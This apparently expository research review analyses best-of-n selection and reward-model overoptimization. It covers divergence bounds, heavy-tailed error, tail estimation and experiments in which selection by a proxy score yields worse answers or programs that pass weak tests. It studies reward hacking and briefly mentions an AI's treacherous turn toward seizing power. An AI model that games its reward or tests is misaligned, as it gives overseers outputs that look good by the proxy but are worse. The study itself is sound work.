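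The post also distinguishes this failure from a treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well until it has a good chance of seizing power. Both involve rare, extreme behaviour, but the theorem does not require the system to have goals of its own or understand its situation. The trade-off between score and divergence determines the best frequency for the extreme outputs.

### Why best-of-n limits more than KL divergence

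Best-of-n cannot reach these policies with a small n, because n limits how much more likely any single output can become. To return an output, the system must first draw it, and the chance that n draws include a given output is at most n times its original probability. Beirami and colleagues' exact formula, which assumes that no two outputs have the same score, gives the same limit. If a fraction F of the reference model's outputs score no higher than a given output, and a fraction G score strictly lower, then F − G is that output's original probability. Best-of-n returns the output with probability Fⁿ − Gⁿ, which is at most n·(F − G). The argument about draws also applies to soft best-of-n and to any other rule that returns one of n independent candidates.

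Best-of-n selection draws n independent outputs and returns the one with the highest score, so it returns any given output with at most n times its probability under the reference model. If harm is never negative, expected harm is therefore at most n times the reference level, whatever the tail of the error and however error and harm depend on each other. Best-of-n can come close to this limit. If one output in a million is harmful and those outputs score highest, best-of-100 returns a harmful output almost exactly once in 10,000 prompts. If a system instead draws outputs until one passes a test, and a fraction w of outputs pass, expected harm is at most 1/w times the reference level, however many draws it takes.

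The policies in the Pareto example need much larger ratios. At t = 1,000, the probability of an outcome above the threshold rises from one in a billion to one in a hundred, a ratio of 10 million. At t = 100,000 the ratio is 100 billion. A system could produce the t = 1,000 policy without any training. On 1% of prompts, it would keep drawing outputs until one scored above 1,000, which would take a billion draws on average.

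When error is heavy-tailed, the average error of the selected output can keep growing with n even under a fixed KL budget. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a rule that returns the top-scoring of n candidates with probability *a*/log n, for some constant *a*, and a random candidate otherwise. Best-of-n is less than log n nats from the reference model, so this mixture is less than *a* nats away at every n. If the score is the Pareto error from above and *a* = 1, the average error of the returned output is about 11 at n = 1,000,000 and 67 at n = 1,000,000,000, although the divergence stays below 1 nat.

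The limit on the ratio is also useful when scores have a maximum. Suppose a reference model's outputs have accurate scores spread evenly between 0 and 10, except that a bug gives one output in a million a score of 1,000. With a KL penalty of weight β = 50, the best policy returns the faulty output 99.8% of the time. Keeping that rate below one in 10,000 requires β of about 216, and the other outputs then average only 5.04, compared with 5 under the reference model. Best-of-100 returns the faulty output once in 10,000 prompts, and its other winners average 9.9. Best-of-n depends only on the faulty output's rank, whereas the KL-penalised policy also depends on the size of its score. Soft best-of-n converges to the KL-penalised policy as n grows with its temperature fixed, so it loses this protection at very large n.

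### Comparing KL, chi-squared and ratio limits

Chi-squared divergence lies between KL divergence and a limit on the maximum ratio. It is the average, under the reference model, of the squared probability ratio, minus 1. At score quantile u, the ratio for best-of-n is n·u^(n−1), so its chi-squared divergence is

χ² = ∫ n²·u^(2n−2) du − 1 = n²/(2n − 1) − 1,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Mroueh proves that this is an upper bound in general. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error can rise by at most its standard deviation times √χ². At n = 100, χ² is 49.3, so the winner's average error is at most 7.0 standard deviations above the reference level. The same inequality applies to true utility, which can fall by at most 7.0 of its own standard deviations.

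Rényi divergence relates all three measures through one parameter, its order α. For α > 1, it is the logarithm of the average of (P/Q)^α under the reference model Q, divided by α − 1. It tends to KL divergence as α falls to 1, equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and tends to the logarithm of the maximum ratio as α goes to infinity.

| Distribution | KL divergence | log(1 + χ²) | log of maximum ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
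| Best-of-100 | 3.62 | 3.92 | 4.61 |
| Pareto example, t = 1,000 | 0.15 | 11.5 | 16.1 |
| Pareto example, t = 100,000 | 0.0024 | 16.1 | 25.3 |

For best-of-100, the three measures nearly agree. In the Pareto example, raising the threshold makes KL divergence smaller and the other two larger, so a limit on either of those two would exclude the policies that a KL budget allows.

Which limit is enough depends on the error's tail. The next table shows how large the average error can be if a policy stays as close to the reference model, by each measure, as best-of-100 does. The last row gives the actual average error for best-of-100 when the score consists entirely of error.

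| Limit | Gaussian, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | Pareto, tail 1/x³ | Pareto, tail 1/x^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL of 3.62 nats | 2.69 | No limit | No limit |
| χ² of 49.3 | 7.02 | 7.58 | No limit |
| Maximum ratio of 100 | 2.67 | 6.96 | 64.6 |
| Actual best-of-100 | 2.51 | 6.29 | 57.8 |

A KL limit works only if the tail is light. The chi-squared limit requires a finite variance, which the last Pareto distribution lacks. The ratio limit requires only a finite mean, because a policy with a maximum ratio of 100 can at worst draw all its outputs from the 1% with the largest errors. The online post therefore suggests capping the ratio for heavy-tailed error. For Gaussian errors, the KL and ratio limits give nearly the same bound, while the chi-squared limit gives a much looser one through Cauchy–Schwarz, so chi-squared is worth using mainly when it is unclear whether the tail is light.

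Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, reach a similar conclusion for bounded scores. If a reward model has root-mean-square error ε on the reference model's outputs, the average size of its error on a new policy's outputs is at most ε·√(1 + χ²), or 7.1ε for best-of-100. Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the reference model, which they define with an extra factor of ½. Their guarantee for best-of-n contains an error term that grows as ε√n, and they construct cases in which the loss is that large, apart from logarithmic factors. KL penalties have no comparable guarantee, because they can let an output's probability grow by an exponential factor. With scores between 0 and 1 and a penalty weight β of 0.1, that factor can reach 22,000, while a chi-squared penalty of the same weight limits it to about ten.

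Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, derive a bound in which the same √(1 + χ²) multiplies the reward model's error. But their scores lie between 0 and 1, and they use "heavy-tailed" to mean that many outputs score close to 1. Their heavy-tailed results therefore do not carry over to the unbounded errors in Kwa and colleagues' theorem.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence of any order above 1 bounds the average score when the error's tail falls at least as fast as e^(−x^θ), up to constants, for some θ > 0. This covers some heavy tails, those with θ below 1, but not Pareto tails. For Pareto tails, the order needed depends on how fast the tail falls. By Hölder's inequality, order α is enough if the error's moment of order α/(α − 1) is finite, so a 1/x³ tail needs an order above 1.5. For best-of-n, they show that the average score grows at most in proportion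 to (log n)^(1/θ), and they conclude that best-of-n avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart. This result limits how far the proxy can rise but does not ensure that the selected output is any better than an ordinary one.

They also compared the penalties by training a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on a small reward model's scores and judging the results with a larger reward model not used in training. To make the scores heavy-tailed, they raised their absolute values to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept the signs. Under a KL penalty, the larger model's ratings rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they mostly rose and levelled off. A second experiment, in which a model searched for token sequences that exploit a reward model, showed the same difference between the penalties. This is evidence that training with a KL penalty can fail when scores are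 extreme, although it does not show that training found the near-zero-divergence policies of the theorem. Some of the Rényi penalties' benefit may also come from their being stronger, because every run used the same penalty weight and Rényi divergence of these orders is never smaller than KL divergence.

Raising scores to a power in this way preserves their order, so it would have no effect on best-of-n.

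## Simulations and measurements of error tails

Many of the proofs describe limits that no real system reaches, so they don't show how much of the predicted damage appears at a feasible n. Gui and colleagues looked for this damage in simulations, where they could choose the tail of the error distribution and see every output's true utility. With a real reward model, the tail is unknown, and researchers have to estimate it from a sample of scores.

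### Simulated errors with known tails

The simulations covered 162 cells, one for each combination of three distributions of true utility, six correlations between score and true utility (from 0.5 to 0.95) and nine kinds of error. In the 54 main cells, true utility was uniform between −1.73 and 1.73, so its standard deviation was 1. In the others, it was either Gaussian or binary, with 0 and 1 equally likely. For each cell, Gui and colleagues drew 20,000 sets of 512 candidates and calculated the winner's average true utility at 18 values of n, from 1 to 512.

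A downturn counted only if true utility peaked before n = 512 and the 95% confidence interval for the later fall lay entirely above zero. The interval was widened because the peak had been picked from the same data. Laplace error is log-concave and so cannot produce a real peak, but five of the six main cells with Laplace error still peaked early in the data. None of the five falls passed the interval test, so none counted as a downturn.

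| Error in the main cells | Result across the six correlations |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | Still rising at n = 512 in all six |
| Laplace | No downturn |
| Student-t, 30 degrees of freedom | Still rising at n = 512 in all six |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | No downturn, but most cells peaked early |
| Student-t, 6, 4, 3 or 2.5 degrees of freedom | Downturn in all six |
| Proportional to true utility | Still rising at n = 512 in all six |

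Student-t error with 30 degrees of freedom has a power-law tail, so true utility must eventually return to the reference model's average. The error looked safe only because n, the number of candidates, stopped at 512. With ν degrees of freedom, the advantage over the reference model eventually shrinks as n^(−1/ν). At n = 512, this factor is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but 0.81 for ν = 30. Reaching 0.08 with ν = 30 would take 512¹², or about 3 × 10³², candidates.

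The decline would start much sooner than that, though still far outside the tested range. Under Student-t error, an extra point of score is most informative about quality when the error is about √ν times its scale, and less informative beyond that. Gui and colleagues therefore estimate that the best n is roughly one divided by the probability of an error at least that large, provided the errors are large compared with the range of quality. This gives an n of about 26 for ν = 5, 200 for ν = 10 and 330,000 for ν = 30. With ν = 10, the peak should fall inside the tested range, but true utility can decline only slightly between n = 200 and n = 512, which fits the unclear result in the table.

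Higher correlation delayed the downturn and made it smaller. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and reduced the fall between the peak and n = 512 from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of true utility. With 6 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, the peak came at n = 128 and the fall was only 0.018 standard deviations. Few users would notice a fall that small, but it still counts as a downturn, so the number of downturns is a poor measure of how much harm heavy tails do at these values of n.

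The distribution of true utility also made a difference:

| True utility | Downturn | Highest at n = 512 | Early peak, no clear fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (main cells) | 24 | 20 | 10 |
| Right or wrong | 28 | 7 | 19 |
| Gaussian | 17 | 31 | 6 |

Downturns were rarest when true utility was Gaussian. A Gaussian distribution has no upper limit, so an excellent output can score as high as one with a large error. Gaussian error produced no downturn with any of the three distributions of true utility.

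The Gaussian noise in those cells had a constant size. Gui and colleagues did 12 further runs in which the size of the noise depended on quality. When the worst outputs had the most noise, true utility peaked and then fell at every correlation up to 0.8. So a developer who knew only that a scorer's errors were Gaussian at each level of quality, and that its scores had a correlation of 0.8 with quality, could not tell whether best-of-512 was a good idea.

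Most of these runs satisfy the theorems' assumptions by construction, so their agreement with the theorems is a check on the mathematics. Gui and colleagues deliberately broke the assumptions in some cells, either by making true utility Gaussian, so that it had no maximum, or by making the error proportional to true utility. All the runs use artificial errors, so they provide little evidence about real reward models. They are mainly useful for showing how large n must be before the tail affects the result. At n = 512, an error with 30 degrees of freedom behaves like a Gaussian one, but an error with 3 does not. For a system with a fixed n, how heavy the tail is over the range that n candidates reach therefore matters more than whether it is heavy in the strict sense.

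### Judging a tail from a sample

A probability plot compares a sample with a known distribution by plotting each sorted score against the value that the distribution would give at the same rank. If the distribution fits, the points lie on a straight line. The exponential is the most useful comparison for error tails because it marks the border between light and heavy tails. An exponential with mean 1 exceeds 2.3 in one draw in 10, 4.6 in one in 100 and 6.9 in one in 1,000, so these levels rise in equal steps. For a standard Gaussian, the levels are 1.3, 2.3 and 3.1, so the steps shrink and the plot bends down. For the Pareto distribution with tail 1/x³, they are 2.2, 4.6 and 10, so the steps grow and the plot bends up.

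The Hill estimator gives a number instead of a picture. It assumes that the far tail falls as a power of x, so that P(X > x) is proportional to x^(−α). The logarithm of how many times larger an extreme value is than some high threshold then has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The estimator averages these logarithms over the k largest values, with the next largest as the threshold:

H = (1/k) · [log(x₁/x₍ₖ₊₁₎) + … + log(xₖ/x₍ₖ₊₁₎)].

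Suppose the four largest scores are 20, 12, 10 and 8, and k = 3. Dividing the top three scores by the fourth gives 2.5, 1.5 and 1.25. The natural logarithms of these ratios average 0.515, so the estimated exponent α is 1/0.515, or about 1.9.

Hsu and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing k. A small k uses only the most extreme scores, where the power law should fit best, but makes the estimate noisy. The standard error is about H/√k, or 20% of H at k = 25. A large k reduces the noise but includes ordinary scores that don't follow the power law. Researchers therefore usually plot H against k and look for a range where H is roughly constant. If the tail is light, H drifts towards zero as the threshold rises. For a standard Gaussian, H is about 0.13 when the threshold is the top 1% and 0.08 when it is the top 0.1%.

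Adding a constant to every score changes the estimate, even though the shape of the tail stays the same. In the example, adding 10 to all four scores lowers H from 0.51 to 0.27. This weakness matters for reward models that learn from comparisons between answers. Only differences between scores affect their training, so the scores have no natural zero. The effect of a shift disappears far enough out in a true power-law tail, but a sample of ordinary size may not reach that far.

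### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues applied these methods to two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. Both had done reasonably well on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Both models scored 30,000 sequences, each made of 1,024 tokens chosen uniformly at random. (The paper's text lists the chat model Llama 7B-chat as the second scorer, but its plots are labeled Starling.) Starling also scored 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens that Llama 7B-chat wrote, each starting from five random tokens.

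| Scorer and text | What the plots showed | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-based model, random tokens | Close to normal | Light |
| Starling, text by Llama 7B-chat | Close to normal; exponential plot bends down; Hill estimate never settles | Light |
| Starling, random tokens | Heavier than normal; one outlier on the exponential plot; Hill estimate near 0.20 at the highest scores | Ambiguous |

Kwa and colleagues considered the Hill estimate of 0.20 compatible with a light tail, although at face value it implies a heavy power-law tail with an exponent of 5. The estimate fluctuated at lower thresholds, and a Gaussian sample of this size would give a value not far below 0.20. They also gave this result less weight because nobody would use random tokens as a reference model. This is reasonable, since their theorem about KL budgets concerns the tail of scores under the reference model, and Llama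 7B-chat is a far more realistic choice.

Random samples rarely contain extreme scores, so Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for strings with high Starling scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of about −0.33 for Llama's ordinary text, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that returned this string 1% of the time and otherwise sampled from Llama would raise the average score by only about 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. A policy with the same divergence could instead draw all its outputs from the top 1/630,000 of the score distribution. If scores are Gaussian, those outputs would average almost five standard deviations above the mean.

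This is the opposite of catastrophic Goodhart, in which the score gained per nat keeps rising as outputs get rarer. Here the gain was about 0.002 points per nat. This string poses even less risk to best-of-n, which would draw it about once in 10⁵⁸² attempts.

### What a sample of scores leaves open

Kwa and colleagues measured the tail of the proxy score U, but their theorems about selection depend on the tail of the error X. They regard a light-tailed score as strong evidence of light-tailed error, and for most purposes it is. Since X = U − V, where V is true utility, an error above x requires either a score above x/2 or a true utility below −x/2. If the upper tail of U and the lower tail of V are both light, the upper tail of X must be light too. The inference can fail when an output does enormous damage but gets an ordinary score. An answer with a true utility of −1,000 and a score of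 2 has an error of 1,002, which the distribution of scores would not reveal. A heavy-tailed score doesn't imply heavy-tailed error either, because a trading agent's score could be heavy-tailed simply because its real profits are.

Sample size is a more serious limit. If a sample of 16,000 outputs includes none of some extreme kind, that kind could still make up to about one in 5,300 of all outputs, at 95% confidence. At that rate, best-of-100 would have a 2% chance of including one, and best-of-10,000 an 85% chance. The sample is therefore fairly reassuring only for small n. It also mixes text from thousands of different openings, whereas best-of-n compares answers to a single prompt. A larger study would have needed little computing time, since all the plots together took about five hours on one H100 processor. The direct search went further into the tail, but it covered a tiny part of the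 more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so Kwa and colleagues do not rule out a heavier tail. Both reward models also date from 2023 and are small by current standards.

Real reward models can be heavy-tailed only over a limited range of scores, and the range that matters depends on how the model is used. If scores follow a power law up to a maximum of 1,000, they are effectively heavy-tailed for a system that rarely reaches that maximum, but bounded for one that reaches it regularly.

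A more basic problem with using tail measurements for best-of-n is that best-of-n picks the winner by rank alone, and changing the scale of the scores can change the tail without changing the ranks. For example, replacing every Gaussian score s with e^s makes the distribution log-normal, and therefore heavy-tailed, but the same outputs win. To predict whether best-of-n will go wrong, a researcher has to know whether good or bad outputs get the highest scores.

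Huang and colleagues came closer to measuring this in an appendix to their 2025 paper. They drew about 20,000 answers to one grade-school math problem from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, and scored them with four reward models of 1.4 to 8 billion parameters. For each reward model, they plotted the scores of correct and incorrect answers separately. Because true utility depends only on whether an answer is correct, each plot shows the shape of the error distribution at one level of utility. With the largest reward model, ARMO-RM, the highest-scoring incorrect answer scored below the highest-scoring correct one. Selecting the highest-scoring of n answers from this pool would therefore always give a correct answer if n were large enough.

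This result is encouraging for ARMO-RM, but it covers only one problem and depends on two answers out of 20,000. A single new incorrect answer with a higher score would reverse it. Huang and colleagues did not fit a tail to either group. Gui and colleagues recommend plotting the tail of incorrect answers' scores, but did not estimate its slope in the public data they used, which had only 32 answers per prompt.

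### Two meanings of "heavy-tailed"

In March 2026, Hsu and colleagues published Hill estimates for 500 prompts with 1,024 responses each, and found that some prompts had light tails and others heavy ones. They define a heavy tail differently from Kwa and colleagues, so their estimates do not contradict the mostly light tails that Kwa and colleagues found. Hsu and colleagues rescale scores to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that the share of responses within a small distance u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ). A large κ, which they call a heavy tail, means that many responses score close to the maximum. The share of responses within 0.01 of the maximum is 10% at κ = 2 and 0.01% at κ = 0.5.

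The paper estimates κ by applying the Hill formula to 1/(1 − score), which becomes very large as the score approaches 1. Each estimate uses the top √N of N responses, or 32 out of 1,024, so its standard error is about 18%. The paper warns that estimates from fewer than 50 responses can be very noisy.

The same scores can be heavy-tailed under one definition and light-tailed under the other. Suppose 1,024 scores are spread as expected under a Pareto distribution with tail 1/x³, and the highest possible score is 100. The ordinary Hill estimator, with k = 32, gives 0.32, which correctly indicates an exponent of about 3 and a heavy tail. After division by 100, the best response scores only about 0.1, and Hsu and colleagues' formula gives 0.014. In their experiment on the 500 prompts, the midpoint between light and heavy treatment was 0.1, so these scores would count as very light-tailed. Their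 selection method, Best-of-Tails, would then favour high scores more aggressively, although under Kwa and colleagues' definition the same scores would be a reason for caution.

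## Experiments that enlarge the pool of candidates

The direct way to find out whether the highest-scoring outputs are good is to draw a large pool of candidates, pick the highest-scoring one at each sample size n, and judge those outputs by a better standard than the proxy score. Researchers have used a larger reward model, an answer key, or a more thorough set of tests as that standard.

### A large reward model as the standard

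Measuring a whole curve of quality against n takes far more human judgements than most researchers can afford. In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model. A 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model wrote answers to a broad range of instructions, and the gold model labelled which answer it scored higher in each of 100,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, then ran best-of-n with each proxy. In this setting an output's true utility is its gold score, which the experimenters can compute for every output.

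As n grew, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, and set the gold score to zero at n = 1. The curves then followed

gold score = d·(α − β·d),

where α is the initial slope and β measures how fast the gains erode. The peak is at d = α/2β, and the gold score is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Measured in candidates, the decline is very slow, because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold score would peak at about 147 candidates and return to its starting level at about 24 million.

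Gao and colleagues chose this formula using pools of up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results well for pools of up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more labels both raised gold scores and weakened the decline, although proxies with fewer than about 2,000 labels learned almost nothing. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than the smaller one because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

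Gao and colleagues also used the same proxies as rewards for reinforcement learning, which required far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in gold score. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence without measurably raising the gold score, so it acted much like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" connects the formula to two of the four Goodhart effects. The proxy score rises more steeply with d than the gold score would if only α applied. The paper attributes this difference to regressional Goodhart, because the selection is partly for noise. It attributes β mostly to extremal Goodhart, because selection moves towards outputs unlike those on which the proxy was trained. On this reading, β is smaller for larger proxies because they are more robust.

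This is a reasonable interpretation, but the curves do not establish it. Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, so the comparison of slopes is rough. Independent noise with heavy tails can also produce a peak. Take the earlier example in which half of all answers are right and the errors follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, and draw a curve of Gao and colleagues' form through the same peak:

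| Candidates | Winner is right, Student-t error | Curve of the form d·(α − β·d) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 73% | 73% |
| 100 | 66% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 58% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 52% | 10% |

The formula's curve and the curve from independent noise still agree to the nearest percentage point at nine times the best n. They diverge later because independent noise cannot take the winner below the reference level, while the formula has no lower limit. A downturn alone therefore does not distinguish extremal Goodhart from regressional Goodhart with heavy tails. The successful predictions up to n = 60,000 are some evidence for an extremal effect, but how strong that evidence is depends on how far past its peak each curve had gone.

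A better test would have scored the winners again with a second proxy trained on different labels. The first proxy always gives the same text the same score, so using it again would add no information.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated this kind of experiment in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026), using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Their formula also accounts for how much preference data the proxy learned from. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance, both for best-of-n and for a method that reweights the reference model's outputs. This close fit makes the formula useful for choosing n or deciding how much data to collect, but the formula is no better than Gao and colleagues' at identifying the cause of a decline.

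Both experiments also have the weakness of using a reward model as the standard. Gao and colleagues point out that reward models may make correlated mistakes, and that their own experiment does not measure any gap between the gold score and what people want. An answer key avoids the first problem and, for math questions, mostly avoids the second.

### Light-tailed scores and falling accuracy

These downturns are hard to reconcile with the light-tailed scores that Kwa and colleagues measured in two open reward models, unless a score's error depends on the output's quality. The downturns suggest that an output may get an extreme score because of features that make it worse.

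Later experiments tested the same two reward models against known correct answers. Selecting answers by either model's score gave worse results than taking a single answer at random.

Huang and colleagues drew about 20,000 answers to each problem from several small language models and resampled pools of different sizes from them. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, selecting answers with the OpenAssistant model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, first raised accuracy and then lowered it as the pool grew. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy with 8,192 candidates per problem, compared with a single answer from Phi-3-Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

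| Task | OpenAssistant (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | ARMO-RM (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −5.6 ± 1.1 | +4.1 ± 1.1 | +12.1 ± 1.0 | +13.1 ± 1.0 |
| MMLU (college math and chemistry) | −5.6 ± 5.5 | +7.6 ± 6.1 | +25.4 ± 6.1 | +16.2 ± 6.4 |
| MATH (harder problems) | +3.3 ± 4.0 | +15.4 ± 4.3 | +41.7 ± 4.4 | +21.7 ± 4.2 |

The drop in performance with the OpenAssistant reward model on GSM8K is about five times its stated uncertainty, while the drop on MMLU could be due to chance. The other three reward models still improved performance at 8,192 candidates, so a very large pool is not harmful in itself.

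When Gui and colleagues used the other model, Starling 7B-alpha, to choose among Python programs, the share of chosen programs that were correct was 16.5 percentage points lower at n = 32 than at n = 1.

Error that is independent of quality cannot produce either result, no matter how heavy its tail is, so the errors of these two reward models on these tasks must depend on quality, as Kwa and colleagues suspected. Heavy tails are not needed to explain the losses, but the experiments do not rule them out. Kwa and colleagues did not sample scores on math solutions or programs, where either model could have a different tail.

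### Which answers get the top scores

Yano and colleagues looked at right and wrong answers separately, and on a much larger scale. They used 2,878 combinations of a problem and a generator, covering math, formal proofs and programming contests, with 10,000 answers for each. Six reward models from near the top of RewardBench 2, a 2025 leaderboard, scored all the answers. A perfect selector's accuracy would have risen quickly with n, but accuracy with the reward models often rose more slowly, levelled off or fell.

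Right answers had the higher mean score in 89% of cases, although wrong answers' scores often varied more. In the other 11%, wrong answers had the higher mean, so if scores are Gaussian, adding even a second candidate makes the selected answer less likely to be right.

A reward model scores the same text the same way each time, so the larger spread must come from differences among the wrong answers. This may be because a problem usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so the wrong answers vary more. Yano and colleagues' design can identify this kind of dependence between error and quality, but it can't show whether the top-scoring wrong answers share some feature that the reward models overrate (an extremal effect) or whether each scored high for its own reasons (closer to a regressional effect).

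Gui and colleagues came closer to answering this with a public collection called PPE. It has 32 answers to each prompt, written by Llama 3 8B, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B or GPT-4o mini. The prompts cover five tasks: math, graduate-level science, general knowledge, Python programming and following precise instructions. They tested 13 reward models on each task, which gave 65 pairs of task and reward model. For each pair, they compared the four top-scoring answers to each prompt with the average of all 32.

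The top four candidates were worse than average for 6 of the 13 reward models on the programming task, MBPP+, and for none of them on the other four tasks.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Right program outscores wrong one | Top four compared with average (percentage points) | Best n | Loss from best n to n = 32 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
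| Nemotron 340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2 7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling 7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

Only Eurus met Gui and colleagues' strict definition of a downturn. Correctness with Eurus peaked at n = 2 and was 0.059 lower at n = 32, with a 95% interval of 0.018 to 0.100. Starling, InternLM2 7B and Nemotron lowered correctness from the first extra candidate, so looking only for peaks would have missed the worst failures. The losses for Skywork and InternLM2 1.8B are less certain.

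If error is independent of quality, the top-scoring outputs are never worse than average, so a clearly negative figure in the third column is evidence that error depends on quality. Eurus is borderline because its figure is close to zero. But it ranked a right program above a wrong one only 54% of the time, so it can have gained only about two percentage points from a second candidate. It then lost 5.9 points from that level, which probably left its choices worse than random ones.

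The wrong programs with the highest scores were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more often came with explanatory prose. They were also slightly more likely to be valid Python and to define the function that the prompt asked for, but 13 percentage points less likely to include examples or assertions. This fits an extremal effect in which the reward models overrate presentation, but it is only a correlation, because Gui and colleagues did not vary the length or prose of the same program. They also tested a deliberately crude rule based on verbosity, and its top four answers were worse than average on all five tasks.

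The generator mattered as much as the reward model. The four programs Eurus scored highest were 13.0 percentage points better than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, but 12.7 points worse when Claude 3 Haiku did. The other five failing reward models also helped with some generators and hurt with others. Gao and colleagues found that the generator made little difference to where the decline began, but they compared only two sizes of the same kind of model. Replacing the generator may therefore make a previously safe value of n unsafe.

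All six reward models that failed in PPE ranked pairs of programs at about chance level or worse. A reward model can in theory rank most pairs of answers correctly and still fail among its top scores, but these six did not fail that way. Gui and colleagues tested how well different measurements identified the cases in which a smaller n would help, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. Ordinary ranking accuracy got 0.97 and a measure of correctness among the top-scoring answers got 0.98, a difference that could be due to chance. The spread of the highest scores got 0.36, further evidence that the shape of the score distribution reveals little by itself. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two proxies with the same average error on held-out labels would hold up equally well under selection, whatever their sizes. Nemotron failed despite having 340 billion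 parameters.

But PPE uses only 32 answers per prompt, so it cannot reveal a flaw that affects only the top 1% of scores. The lack of failures on the other four tasks is therefore evidence only about small pools.

### Changing only the reward model's input

Gui and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment with larger pools. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 256 answers to each of 500 problems from MATH-500 and 1,319 from GSM8K, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, none of the eight resulting curves had a downturn larger than chance could explain.

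The only clear decline, described earlier, came when Tulu, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored the MATH-500 answers without the questions. Gui and colleagues replaced each question with a placeholder. They also tried pairing each answer with the question from a different problem.

| Tulu's input | Right answer outscores wrong one | Top 1% compared with average (percentage points) | Best n | Loss from best n to n = 256 (percentage points) |
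|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5 (could be chance) |
| Answer only | 58% | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Placeholder and answer | 70% | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8 (could be chance) |
| Wrong question and answer | 61% | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0 (could be chance) |

The answers were identical in all four versions, so the differences must come from how Tulu scored them, not from changes in the generator. The experiment does not isolate what went wrong in the scoring, because removing the question also changed the answer's role in the conversation. The answer is normally the assistant's reply to the user's question, but in the answer-only version it was the user's message.

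The placeholder version removed the information but kept the roles, and the clear decline disappeared, so the change of role may have caused the decline. Gui and colleagues did not run the version needed to test this, which would keep the question but change the role, for example by putting question and answer together in the user's message. The decline could also require both changes at once. Whatever its cause, the decline is not general, because the answer-only format produced no clear downturn for the other three reward models or for Tulu on GSM8K.

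The grader marked an answer correct only if it had a final answer in a box that matched exactly. In the answer-only version, Tulu's top 1% of answers contained a box 2.6 percentage points less often than the rest, so some of the apparent loss may come from formatting rather than mathematics. These top answers were also shorter, so a preference for longer answers cannot explain the decline.

If the unfamiliar format is the cause, this is an unusual kind of extremal Goodhart effect. Such effects normally occur because selection reaches unfamiliar outputs. Here the experimenters made every input unfamiliar, even at n = 1, and selection then exposed the resulting errors.

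### Tests that pass or fail

When unit tests are the proxy, the errors that matter are false positives, or wrong programs that pass. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured them in 2024 on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems whose original tests cover few cases. They used the original tests to accept or reject programs and larger test suites to check whether the accepted ones were correct.

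False positives limit accuracy no matter how much computation is used. Weaker models also produced more false positives, so a weak model with unlimited attempts could not always match a single attempt by a strong one. When Stroebl and colleagues counted a wrong program as worse than no program, the best number of attempts was often below 10.

This last result may seem odd, since each new attempt is as reliable as the one before. Suppose that an attempt at some problem is correct and passes with probability p, and is wrong but passes with probability f. If a correct program is worth 1, a wrong one costs c and returning nothing is worth 0, then allowing up to K attempts has an expected value of

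[(p − c·f)/(p + f)] · [1 − (1 − p − f)^K].

Only the second factor depends on K, and it increases with K. So on a single problem, more attempts always help if p is greater than c·f and always hurt if p is smaller. An intermediate K can be best only for a mixture of problems.

Suppose that 70% of problems are easy, with p = 0.6 and f = 0.02, and that the model cannot solve the other 30% but passes their tests by mistake 5% of the time.

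| Attempts allowed | Problems with a correct program returned | Problems with a wrong program returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 3% |
| 4 | 66% | 8% |
| 10 | 68% | 14% |
| 100 | 68% | 32% |

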